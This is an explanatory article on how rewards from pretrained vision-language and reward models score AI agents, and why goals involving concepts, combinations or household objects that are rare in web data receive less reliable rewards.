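# How reward quality from foundation models differs between common and rare goals

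## How a pretrained model is used to score an agent

A foundation-model reward is a training score for an AI agent that comes from a model pretrained on large amounts of web data. It replaces a score that a programmer defines in code or that a person gives after watching the agent. Researchers adopted such rewards because for many real tasks nobody can write a correct scoring rule, and collecting enough human ratings for training is expensive. A model that has learned from the web how words and pictures go together can score a task from a one-sentence description. But the web contains far more of some things than of others, and the quality of the score may depend on what the description is about.

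Suppose a household robot receives two instructions, "put the mug on the shelf" and "put the ocarina on the shelf". An ocarina is a small, rounded wind instrument, so the robot's movements are much the same for both objects. Mugs are common in web photographs, but *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) lists the ocarina among the 290 least frequent concepts across the web datasets it examined. If one pretrained model scores both tasks, its reward may specify the ocarina goal less reliably than the mug goal, and the robot may then learn to serve users with common goals better than users with rare ones.

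The answer depends on how reinforcement learning works. An agent acts, receives a number after each step or at the end of an attempt, and changes its behaviour so as to collect more. The number is the reward, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the aim as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected value

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

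where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the formula refers to what the person meant. The policy may take the instruction as an input, but the reward alone settles which response to it counts as right.

### Similarity between a sentence and a picture

The simplest method uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that much of the early research in this area relies on. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. For each batch of $N$ images and their captions, they adjusted the encoders so that the vectors of the $N$ true pairs pointed in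 similar directions and those of the $N^2-N$ false pairs did not. The cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how similar their directions are.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this cosine directly as a reward. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the vector that the text encoder makes of the goal sentence, for instance "a humanoid robot kneeling", and let $\mathbf{v}_s$ be the vector that the image encoder makes of a picture of the environment in state $s$. Then

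$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_s}{|\mathbf{u}|\,|\mathbf{v}_s|},$$

the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The training program encodes the sentence once, encodes the pictures in batches as the agent produces them, and passes the cosines to a standard learning algorithm.

A raw cosine also responds to parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the goal. As an optional correction, the user writes a second sentence for the neutral state ("a humanoid robot"). With $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ for the vectors of goal, baseline and picture, all scaled to length one, and $L$ for the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, the reward becomes

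$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s) = 1-\tfrac12\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\big\|^2 .$$

At $\alpha=0$ the reward is the plain cosine similarity, and at $\alpha=1$ only movement along the line from baseline to goal counts. This line comes from the text encoder, so if CLIP has learned a word badly, the correction is probably flawed too.

Both encoders are trained on web data, which Radford and colleagues gathered by looking for captions containing any of 500,000 search terms. The core of the list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They added strongly associated word pairs, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and entries from WordNet, a lexical database. They kept up to 20,000 image-caption pairs per term. This cap limits the number of examples of the most common concepts, but it can't supply pictures of things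 that rarely appear on the web. Because the core of the list comes from English Wikipedia, the list is also weighted towards what people write about in English.

### Choosing among alternative goals

With the same kind of encoders one can put a different question: which goal on a list does the picture match best? Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compute for a picture $o$ and a goal $l$

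$$p_{o,l}=\frac{\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau\big)},\qquad r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_{o,l}>\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders and the sum runs over the goals on the list. The first expression is a softmax, which turns similarities into shares that add up to one; a small temperature $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between them. The threshold $\beta$ then makes the result a yes or a no. Baumli and colleagues draw the alternatives at random from goals that an agent can achieve in the environment, keep them fixed through training, and end an episode as soon as the reward arrives.

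A small difference in similarity can decide whether the agent gets a reward. Suppose $\tau=0.01$, $\beta=0.5$ and three alternatives each have a similarity of 0.25 to the picture. If the true goal has a similarity of 0.28, its share is 0.87 and the agent gets its reward. If the true goal has a similarity of 0.26, its share is 0.48 and the agent gets nothing, even though the true goal still has the highest similarity.

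The softmax has an advantage over the raw cosine because it cancels anything about a picture that raises or lowers its match with every sentence equally. It does not cancel a handicap specific to one sentence, such as a word that was rare in CLIP's training data. The score also depends on which alternatives the experimenter lists, not only on the web-trained encoders. For example, an ocarina is presumably easier to pick out against "mug", "lamp" and "book" than against "whistle" and "flute".

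### A model that gives a grade

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text as input. Many current VLMs answer in text, so a developer can ask one for a score. Lee and colleagues give the model the instruction and the full video of an attempt and ask for a grade from 1 to 5. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress with major or multiple requirements unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means every requirement is met.

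A whole number hides how close the call was. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, who built a set of video-labelling models at NVIDIA, therefore read off the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_5$ that their model gives to the five possible digits, and compute

$$\hat y=\frac{\big(\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p_k\big)-1}{4},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. A model that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 3 thus yields a reward of 0.375. The NVIDIA model can also grade against a rubric that the user writes for the occasion, with points for each step of the task.

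When an agent's work consists of text, a language model can grade it without images, and is then usually called an LLM judge. Baumli and colleagues mention earlier research in which a language model supplied the yes-or-no reward in negotiation games.

Web data affects the scores through the underlying pretrained model, and fine-tuning may leave parts of that model unchanged. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, an open VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 45,072 scored robot episodes but froze its image encoder, the part that processes images. The encoder therefore still couldn't distinguish anything it had failed to distinguish after pretraining. Leng and colleagues updated the image encoder, but at a lower learning rate than the rest of the model. Some content is also more common than other content in robot footage. Lee and colleagues found many of their source datasets so repetitive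 that they took at most 1,200 episodes from each.

### A model fitted to human comparisons

It is usually easier to get a reliable verdict on which of two answers is better than to get a reliable mark for either. A preference-trained reward model exploits this. Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two responses, $A$ and $B$, and pick one. The developer then fits a scoring function $r$ to predict their choices, with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

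$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}} .$$

When the scores are equal, the annotator has a 50% chance of preferring $A$. The chance rises to 73% if $A$ leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Fitting adjusts $r$ to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, and $r$ then serves as the reward. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt would leave the fit unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt is worth as much as a 3 on another.

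The scoring function is trained on human comparisons, but it starts as a pretrained language model and keeps some of that model's biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model trained by the same developer on the same comparisons gave them to versions of "Freedom". Across 54 such prompts, the Gemma group tended to favour words for relationships and the Llama group words for individual achievement, a medium-sized difference. The word probabilities of the underlying pretrained models showed the same split. Training on human comparisons therefore seems to adjust the biases from pretraining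 rather than replace them.

### Which methods are in use in 2026

Robotics research has shifted its emphasis from CLIP to larger models that give grades. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a July 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, places similarity scores in an earlier phase and describes recent systems as prompting or fine-tuning large VLMs to estimate how far a task has progressed. One of these systems, TOPReward, asks an unmodified VLM whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the word "true" as the reward. The survey also includes methods in which a language model writes the reward as program code. These usually read the state of a simulator or an instrumented setting and don't need to judge images during training.

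*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains three separate versions of one VLM. One estimates progress in tenths, one decides whether the task is complete, and one compares a frame with an earlier frame and returns +1 or −1. All three improved a robot policy in simulation, and the progress version improved it most. The NVIDIA models label up to 200,000 hours of video a day for the company's GR00T robot policies. Each step's label depends on later footage, so Leng and colleagues (2026) intend the step-by-step labels for recorded data and not for live training.

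Rewards fitted to human comparisons remain central to training language models. Robotics has borrowed the idea. In a 2024 method that Zhang and colleagues describe, a VLM replaces the human annotators, and developers fit a reward model to its comparisons. If the reward model is also pretrained, web data affects the reward through both models. Most of the robot systems in the survey take the goal as a sentence, so the frequency of words matters as well as the frequency of objects.

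### What "rare" can mean

A goal can be rare in three senses. Its wording or appearance may be infrequent in the pretraining data, people may seldom request it from an agent, or it may belong to a minority, with most other users wanting something different or not caring. From here on, "rare goal" has the first meaning, which is the kind of rarity Udandarao and colleagues measured when they searched captions and images for 4,029 concepts.

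A robot in an ocarina workshop might shelve ocarinas all day, with everyone there wanting it to. Although this goal is common in the workshop, the reward may still be poor because the web has few examples of it. The workshop's only vegetarian might ask the same robot for a lunch without meat. This is a minority's wish, but the web is full of recipes and photographs for such lunches, so the model should be able to recognize one. If something goes wrong, a likelier cause is a reward model whose annotators mostly preferred meat.

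Experiments do not always distinguish how well known a goal is from how often it appears in the model's training data. Baumli and colleagues, for example, use one set of goals with ten common phone apps and another that adds fifty less well-known ones. They group the apps by familiarity and do not count how often each appears in CLIP's training data.

### What makes a reward good or bad

The reward gap is the difference between the score for achieving a goal and the score for a near miss, say the ocarina on the shelf and the ocarina on the table below it. When the gap is small, training pushes the policy only weakly towards the last step. Rocamonde and colleagues derive a related quantity for tasks in which the true reward $R$ is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. The correlation between $R$ and the CLIP reward is

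$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{\text{Var}(R)}}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(R_{\text{CLIP}})}}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{CLIP}}\mid\text{goal}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{CLIP}}\mid\text{not goal}]\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the gap between two average scores, and the fraction compares that gap with the spread of the scores. A gap of 0.02 is substantial if CLIP's scores otherwise barely vary, but small if they vary by 0.1 for unrelated reasons. The second average includes every state short of the goal, even those far from it, so $\rho$ can be high even when a near miss scores almost the same as the goal.

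A yes-or-no reward can give a false positive, rewarding an attempt that failed, or a false negative, withholding the reward from one that succeeded. False positives lower precision, the share of rewarded attempts that succeeded, and false negatives lower recall, the share of successful attempts that were rewarded. Raising the threshold $\beta$ generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), a study of robot policies that turn pictures and instructions into movements, treats precision as essential because false positives push learning in the wrong direction. It also calls for enough recall to give the policy some successes to learn from. Both reward models it tested did badly on one of four groups of simulated tasks, and policies improved least on that group.

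Models differ a good deal in how they balance missed failures against false alarms. On recordings of a two-armed robot, Leng and colleagues report that their NVIDIA model caught 53% of the half-second steps that human annotators had marked as failures, but also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. No general-purpose model caught more than 12% of the failures, and GPT-6 Astra, otherwise the strongest competitor, caught none. In the examples they print, Astra detected the dropped part or the missed grasp but labeled it "suboptimal".

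For grades from 1 to 5, the usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the human one. On the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 had an average error of 0.81 grades overall, but 0.28 on one subset and 1.37 on another. Newer models do better overall. Leng and colleagues report errors of 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.40 for their own model. An overall average can hide large differences between subsets, but the differences here are not evidence about rare goals, because the subsets vary in robot, scene and camera, and nobody sorted them by how rare the goals were.

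Pairwise accuracy is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses or attempts. Guessing yields 50%. Robot benchmarks often report Kendall's $\tau$ instead, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Leng and colleagues report a $\tau$ of 0.72 for their model and 0.82 for GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar robot recordings. Without ties, those figures would correspond to 86% and 91% of pairs in the right order.

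A reward can pass every such test within each goal and still fail when an agent learns many goals at once, because the scores may not be comparable across goals. For example, CLIP might give a mug 0.30 on the shelf and 0.24 just below it, but give an ocarina 0.24 on the shelf and 0.23 just below it (these numbers are also invented). Pairwise accuracy is perfect for both objects, but no single cut-off works for both, because any value high enough to reject the misplaced mug also rejects the correctly placed ocarina. Zhang and colleagues warn that raw scores from frozen models often need normalising or thresholding before they can be used as rewards. One of the models of Wu and colleagues avoids the need for a common scale by comparing two frames of the same attempt, though it must still identify which frame is closer to the goal.

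## How often a concept appears online and how well models recognise it

A reward model can detect that an ocarina is on the shelf only if it recognises ocarinas. CLIP and similar models are likely to do worse on things that rarely appear online. To measure how much worse, researchers count how often each concept occurs in the pretraining data and compare the count with a model's accuracy on new pictures. Udandarao and colleagues did this for 4,029 concepts.

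### Counting concepts

The concepts come from 27 standard tests for image models. Some are class names, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth", and others are nouns from test captions. To count how often each concept appears in captions, a program reduces each noun to its dictionary form and builds an index of the captions containing each word. For a concept of several words, the program looks up each word separately and keeps the captions that contain all of them.

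Pictures have no words to index, so Udandarao and colleagues ran an image-tagging model called RAM++ over each dataset. They gave it the full list of concepts, each with a description written by GPT-4. They accepted a tag only if its probability was at least 0.7, which misses some pictures but excludes most false matches. The final count for a concept is the number of examples in which both the caption and the picture contain it.

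Requiring a concept to appear in both the caption and the picture makes a difference, because web captions often don't describe their pictures. In LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, caption and picture had no concept in common in 5% of cases. In YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr, the figure was 36%. A manual check of 200 pairs gave similar results for both datasets.

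The study covers five pretraining datasets, each with between 3 million and 400 million examples. It tests 34 models, of which ten are CLIP models and 24 generate images from text. The CLIP models had to either choose the right class name for a picture without seeing any labelled examples or match captions with pictures.

### The log-linear rule

Accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of examples adds about the same number of percentage points. Suppose that 1,000 examples of a concept give 40% accuracy and 100,000 give 70% (these numbers are invented). The rule is then

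$$A(n)=40+15\,\log_{10}\frac{n}{1000},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $A(n)$ the accuracy in per cent. A concept with 1,000 examples needs a hundred times as many, or 99,000 more, to reach 70%. A concept with 10 examples starts at 10% and would also gain 30 points from a hundredfold increase, which in its case means only 990 more examples. For something really rare, though, the web may not have even those.

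Under the invented rule, the difference in accuracy between two concepts depends only on the ratio of their counts, so a larger web crawl with the same proportions would not narrow it. If mugs are a hundred times as common as ocarinas, their accuracies differ by 30 points. A crawl ten times the size would raise both by 15 points and leave them 30 points apart, at least until accuracy on mugs approached 100%.

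The measured slopes are less steep than the invented one. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of three of the study's CLIP models on concepts with different numbers of pretraining examples.

| Pretraining data and model | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs (CC-3M), small model | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| 400 million pairs (LAION-400M), small model | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
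| 400 million pairs (LAION-400M), larger model | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Both LAION models gain about 6 points on average for each tenfold increase in a concept's count, but the gain grows from about 4 points to 9, so the straight line is only an approximation. Udandarao and colleagues also averaged the results for concepts with similar counts before plotting them, and a single concept can lie well above or below the line. Even concepts with a count of zero reached 47% with the small LAION model. The strict tagging threshold probably explains part of this, since it can miss examples that are in the data.

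For the two smallest datasets, accuracy dips again among the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suspect this is because very common words often have several meanings ("watch", "bear") or cover things that look quite different ("dog"). So models can still find it hard to recognise a goal described in everyday words if those words are vague.

### What is rare in one crawl is rare in the others

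More than two thirds of the concepts fall in a long tail, with almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. This tail is largely the same across datasets. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies of four datasets, although the datasets differ greatly in size and filtering. Models trained on different crawls will therefore probably be weak on many of the same concepts.

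Deliberate balancing has helped less than one might think. MetaCLIP, a later reconstruction of CLIP's recipe, kept the cap of 20,000 examples per search term. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports, based on MetaCLIP's statistics, that terms had only about 1,200 examples on average and that over half had fewer than 50.

To test models on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built a dataset called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of them, including the ocarina. The concepts' median count in LAION-400M is about 98. Many are bird species or aircraft models, but others are household objects that a domestic robot could well have to handle, such as the ladle and the letter opener. The dataset has 130,000 pictures, which the researchers checked by hand. They collected only pictures posted after January 2023, to limit overlap with the pretraining data.

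All 40 CLIP models that Udandarao and colleagues tested did worse on these pictures of rare concepts than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. They put the drop at up to 20 percentage points, but the drops in their full list of scores range from 12 to 37 points. The largest original OpenAI model in the list, for example, scored 76% on ImageNet and 45% on the rare concepts.

### Using a better-known name

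Counting only exact matches for a concept's name can underestimate how often the concept appears, because a caption may call a sneaker a running shoe or a trainer. Parashar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each concept and searched the LAION captions for all of them. Searching for the animal "tiger" also returned captions about tiger sharks and Tiger Woods, so they had a second language model, Llama 2, compare each caption with a definition of the concept and discard the irrelevant ones. They adjusted the definitions until at least 85% of the retained captions in a small sample were correct. Unlike Udandarao and colleagues, they did not look for concepts in the images.

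Their results agree with the log-linear pattern. CLIP models that classify 60–80% of ImageNet images correctly overall score below 10% on each of more than ten classes, including the night snake, one of the rarest in the captions. Accuracy also rose with frequency on most of the other eight test sets. The exception was a set of textures with overlapping labels, such as "dotted" and "polka dotted".

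Parashar and colleagues used the synonym counts to develop a simple remedy called REAL-Prompt. It replaces the name of a class with its most frequent synonym, so that "cash machine" becomes "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION. A filter first removes synonyms that the text encoder places closer to another class ("big cat" for a tiger might match pictures of tabby cats). With a small CLIP model, REAL-Prompt raised average accuracy on eight test sets from 62.6% to 66.0%. The gain was 8.6 points on flowers and 0.7 on ImageNet.

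A more elaborate version, REAL-Linear, searches the pretraining data for images whose captions contain any of the synonyms. It keeps up to 500 images per class, so that common and rare classes have similar numbers of images. It then trains a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors, leaving CLIP unchanged, and combines this classifier with the renamed text prompts. The average rose further, to 67.8%.

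Parashar and colleagues compared the rarest fifth of the classes in each of nine test sets with the other four fifths. Before any remedy, accuracy averaged 65.7% on the common classes and 52.5% on the rare ones, a difference of about 13 points. Renaming helped rare classes more and reduced the difference to 11 points. Retrieving images helped common classes more and widened it to between 16 and 17 points, although rare classes also improved. On ImageNet alone, both remedies narrowed the difference slightly.

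Both remedies can only use what is already in the data. A car listed as "Audi S6 Sedan 2011" has no popular nickname and appears in few captions. Accuracy on the rarest cars rose by less than one point with either method. For aircraft, retrieval added 15.5 points on common types and 1.6 on the rarest. On satellite photographs of land use, renaming raised accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes from 24% to 42%, but retrieval lowered it to 19%, because LAION had at most one matching image for some classes. That fifth contains only two classes, so the satellite figures are uncertain. "Ocarina" is already the usual name of the instrument, so renaming would presumably help little with the goal in our example.

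### Is rarity itself the cause?

Rare concepts may be inherently harder to recognise. A night snake differs from other snakes in small details, while few other kitchen objects look like a mug. If people write less about things that are difficult to tell apart, frequency and accuracy would be correlated even if additional examples made no difference.

Counting could introduce a similar bias, because RAM++ is also a recognition model and may miss the same things that CLIP recognises poorly. But Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend when they counted concepts in captions alone, so RAM++'s errors can't fully explain it.

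In one of two further controls, they tested a CLIP model trained on a 200-million-example version of LAION after the 50 million examples most similar to test pictures were removed. Accuracy fell substantially but still rose with concept frequency, so it is unlikely that common concepts do well merely because the training data contain near copies of the test pictures. The control does little to rule out difficulty as an explanation, because hard concepts remain hard after the removal.

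The other control addresses that objection more directly. Udandarao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions, for which a different mix of concepts had been chosen. A snake species is presumably as difficult to recognise in this dataset as on the web, but its frequency may be quite different. Accuracy again followed frequency. Tracking individual concepts that are common in one dataset and rare in the other would be more convincing still, but the study does not do this.

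I find the renaming experiment of Parashar and colleagues the most persuasive evidence,

 because it leaves the picture alone and changes only the word. Accuracy on the rarest flowers rose by 8 points although the photographs were exactly as difficult as before. Even so, a common synonym can have other advantages. "Thorn apple" suggests an apple with thorns, and an image generator given that name drew one. The synonym "datura" is more frequent, but it is also less misleading.

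In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on 495 short videos, 45 for each of 11 emotions. They could not see the pretraining data, so they used how often each emotion word appears in Google Books as a substitute. This frequency correlated with the models' scores at 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, Gemini scored 0.60 for happiness and 0.26 for disappointment, while Qwen scored 0.54 and 0.07.

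The models often labelled disappointment as sadness but rarely the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the models default to the more common label, because mistakes would go both ways if the two emotions merely looked alike. When they fine-tuned Qwen on about 1,500 videos, split equally among the emotions, it improved on the rare ones, so it was able to learn them. But fine-tuning also teaches a model how often to use each label. The correlations rest on 11 emotions and on book frequencies, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge are only a rough guide to the training data.

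Rebalancing training data has also helped on broader tests. In *From Head to Tail*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA 1.5, an open VLM that uses CLIP's image encoder. They found that the data used after pretraining to teach it to follow instructions also has a long tail. When they removed redundant examples of common things and added artificial examples of rare ones, average performance on eleven tests rose by a relative 4.36% without increasing the amount of data. Performance on the rarest 30% of concepts also improved.

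Together, these experiments make it likely that rarity causes some of the measured difference. It is still unclear how much comes from rarity and how much from difficulty, because nobody has varied the pretraining frequency of the same concepts while holding everything else fixed.

### Whether larger models close the gap

Larger CLIP models do better on rare concepts, and they improve faster on these than on ImageNet. Among the high-capacity models that Udandarao and colleagues tested, each additional point on ImageNet goes with about 1.58 additional points on "Let It Wag!", a test of rare concepts. The best model scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on "Let It Wag!". If the trend continued, closing that gap would take about 20 more points on ImageNet, but fewer than 17 remain. This crude extrapolation suggests that the gap would shrink considerably but not quite disappear.

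Their full scores also make it possible to roughly separate the effects of model size and data size. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the smallest was 25 points worse on rare concepts than on ImageNet, while the largest, with 17 times as many parameters, was 17 points worse. More data of the same kind had less effect. For models of the same design, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has about five times as many examples, reduced the gap by 2 or 3 points. This is not far from the log-linear rule's prediction of no change.

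Better filtering of training data seems to matter more than quantity. One mid-sized model architecture scored 44% on the rare concepts when trained on LAION-2B, but 53% when trained on DataComp-1B, a more carefully selected dataset about half as large. The gap between its scores on the rare concepts and on ImageNet fell from 26 points to 21.

### Newer models

All of these CLIP models are several years behind the VLMs that developers now use to grade robots. In January 2026, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldVQA*, tested newer models with 3,500 questions that ask for the name of something in a picture. The answer has to be specific. If the picture shows a Bichon Frise, "dog" counts as wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best with 47.4%, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 with 36.8% and GPT-5.2 with 28.0%. (Zhou and colleagues work at Moonshot AI, the company that makes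 Kimi.)

These percentages exaggerate how often the models fail on ordinary pictures, because Zhou and colleagues tested five leading models on the candidate questions, discarded every question that all five got right, and kept only some of the remaining easy ones. Their comparison with web frequency is more informative. They looked up how common each answer is in MetaCLIP's vocabulary and found that the easy questions, including the discarded ones, were mostly about common things, while the harder questions were more often about rare things. For every question that all five models failed, people checked that the picture was clear and the answer correct. Bad photographs therefore don't explain these failures, although a rare species may still be intrinsically harder to identify than a famous logo.

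The models were also overconfident. When asked for a confidence score, Gemini 3 Pro gave 95% or more on over 85% of the questions, but it got fewer than half right. For plants, animals and cultural objects, models often gave a general word such as "flower" instead of the specific name. In a reward, this could be harmless if the goal is to pick any flower, but serious if the goal is to pick a freesia.

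Scores have risen since, at least on related tests. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (November 2026), a benchmark of questions that require visual knowledge, reports 57.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54.2% for the largest Qwen3.5 model. Larger models did better within both the Gemini and Qwen families. However, these are overall scores, which can rise without the gap between common and rare subjects narrowing.

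Letting a model look things up does not remove the gap either. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that searches Wikipedia-based sources before it answers a question about a picture. It was right 74% of the time about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more than 10,000 views a month, and 41% of the time about those with fewer than 100. A rival system showed nearly the same difference. The sources didn't cover the subject in 26% of a sample of 1,200 failures. Page views measure what people read about, not what was in the training data, and the questions test factual knowledge as well as recognition. Still, the result suggests that reference works also cover less popular subjects less well.

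### Rare combinations of common words

A goal can also be rare when every word in it is common. "Put the mug in the aquarium" contains nothing unusual, but few web pictures show a mug in an aquarium. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether such combinations cause trouble of their own. They needed a measure that does not simply reflect how common the individual words are, and used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

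$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the frequencies of the two words in captions and $p(a,b)$ is the frequency with which they occur together. To take invented numbers, suppose "mug" and "aquarium" each occur in one caption out of 1,000. By chance alone they would meet in one caption out of a million, or 400 times in LAION-400M. If they actually meet 40 times, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is negative. If they meet 4,000 times, it is positive.

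Qu and Xie generated pictures for 200,000 pairs, each combining an ImageNet object with something else, and asked a CLIP model to name the object. Accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.97. The model was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. Because the image generator may also draw unusual combinations badly, Qu and Xie then took real ImageNet photographs and pasted in a small picture of another object, covering at most a tenth of the image. The correlation was lower, at 0.75, but the accuracy gap was still 10 points.

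The weakness carries over to VLMs built on CLIP. LLaVA 1.5 was about 15 points less accurate when answering open-ended questions about pictures with the least usual combinations of words. Using a larger image encoder helped only a little, reducing the difference on the generated pictures from 14.8 points to 13.4 across four sizes of CLIP. Qu and Xie also fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects, which almost eliminated the difference on new photographs of that kind but had little effect on the generated pictures.

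Collecting examples of every combination is unrealistic, because the 21,718 words in Qu and Xie's analysis form about 236 million pairs alone. Models can handle some combinations they have never seen, but Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* that CLIP's accuracy on unseen combinations rises with the frequency of the individual concepts. An ocarina in an aquarium would presumably be harder for CLIP to recognise than a mug in an aquarium, even if it had seen neither combination.

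Familiar combinations cause a different kind of error. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA was more likely to answer "yes" when the things in a question often occur together on the web. Such a model may be biased towards "yes" when asked whether the mug is on the shelf, partly because mugs are usually on shelves.

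## Whose objects and surroundings are rare in web data

A goal can also look unusual even when its wording is ordinary. "Put the pot on the stove" is an ordinary instruction, but in one home in Togo the stove is a charcoal fire. The web has many pictures of stoves, but presumably few that look like this one. A reward model that learned the word "stove" from gas and electric cookers may give a low score to a pot that is exactly where the user wanted it.

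### Common words for uncommon objects

The example from Togo comes from Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of household objects and activities in 63 countries. Each photograph has a topic, such as "bed", and the household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to $19,671 after adjusting for local prices. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) relabelled the collection to record each object's function and usual name. Depending on the household, people sleep on a Western bed, a Nepali charpai or a Malawian straw mat. They clean their teeth with a plastic toothbrush, a chewing stick or charcoal.

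Counting captions does not reveal this kind of rarity. Suppose 200 of a dataset's 100,000 stove pictures show charcoal stoves. A count like that of Udandarao and colleagues would put "stove" at 100,000, and the log-linear rule would predict high accuracy. For the household in Togo, 200 is probably a better count to base the prediction on.

Other objects also have names that are rare. Nwatu and colleagues searched the class lists of seven well-known image datasets for the 100 objects that occur least often in their relabelled collection, such as the calabash. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 8 of them, and Open Images, with almost 20,000 classes, includes 61. Thirty-four of the objects are in none of the seven lists, although a few may be there under a synonym. This is only indirect evidence about web frequency, because a dataset's makers choose which classes to name. The names of many regional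 dishes, garments and ceremonies are presumably rare too.

A user can sometimes avoid a rare name by choosing a better-known one, as in the renaming experiment of Parashar and colleagues. That won't help with the charcoal stove, because "stove" is already the well-known name. Nwatu and colleagues described the object's purpose instead. They had CLIP pick out the pictures for each of 270 topics, first by name and then by a phrase such as "object that provides a place to sleep". The phrases reduced the difference in recall between the richer and poorer halves of the pictures by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 in SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind.

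The phrases also lowered recall overall, because CLIP tends to respond to single nouns. A query for an object that cleans dishes returned dishes and cutlery. Using the name and the purpose together worked better, with recall improving markedly for the poorer homes and falling slightly for the richer ones.

### Who and what the datasets show

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) studied who appears in Conceptual Captions, an early web-crawled dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. They ran a person detector, checked a sample of the results by hand, and asked three crowd workers to judge the age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity of each person. By majority vote, 63.6% of the 35,347 people were men and 62.5% were White. The workers put 79.7% of them in the lighter half of a skin-tone scale and 15.7% in the darker half. The sample contained 13,651 White men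 and 823 Black women.

These are the impressions of 84 workers, three quarters of them American, not facts about the people in the pictures. The difference between lighter and darker skin was 64 percentage points in the web crawl, compared with 53 in MSCOCO, an older dataset with captions written by people.

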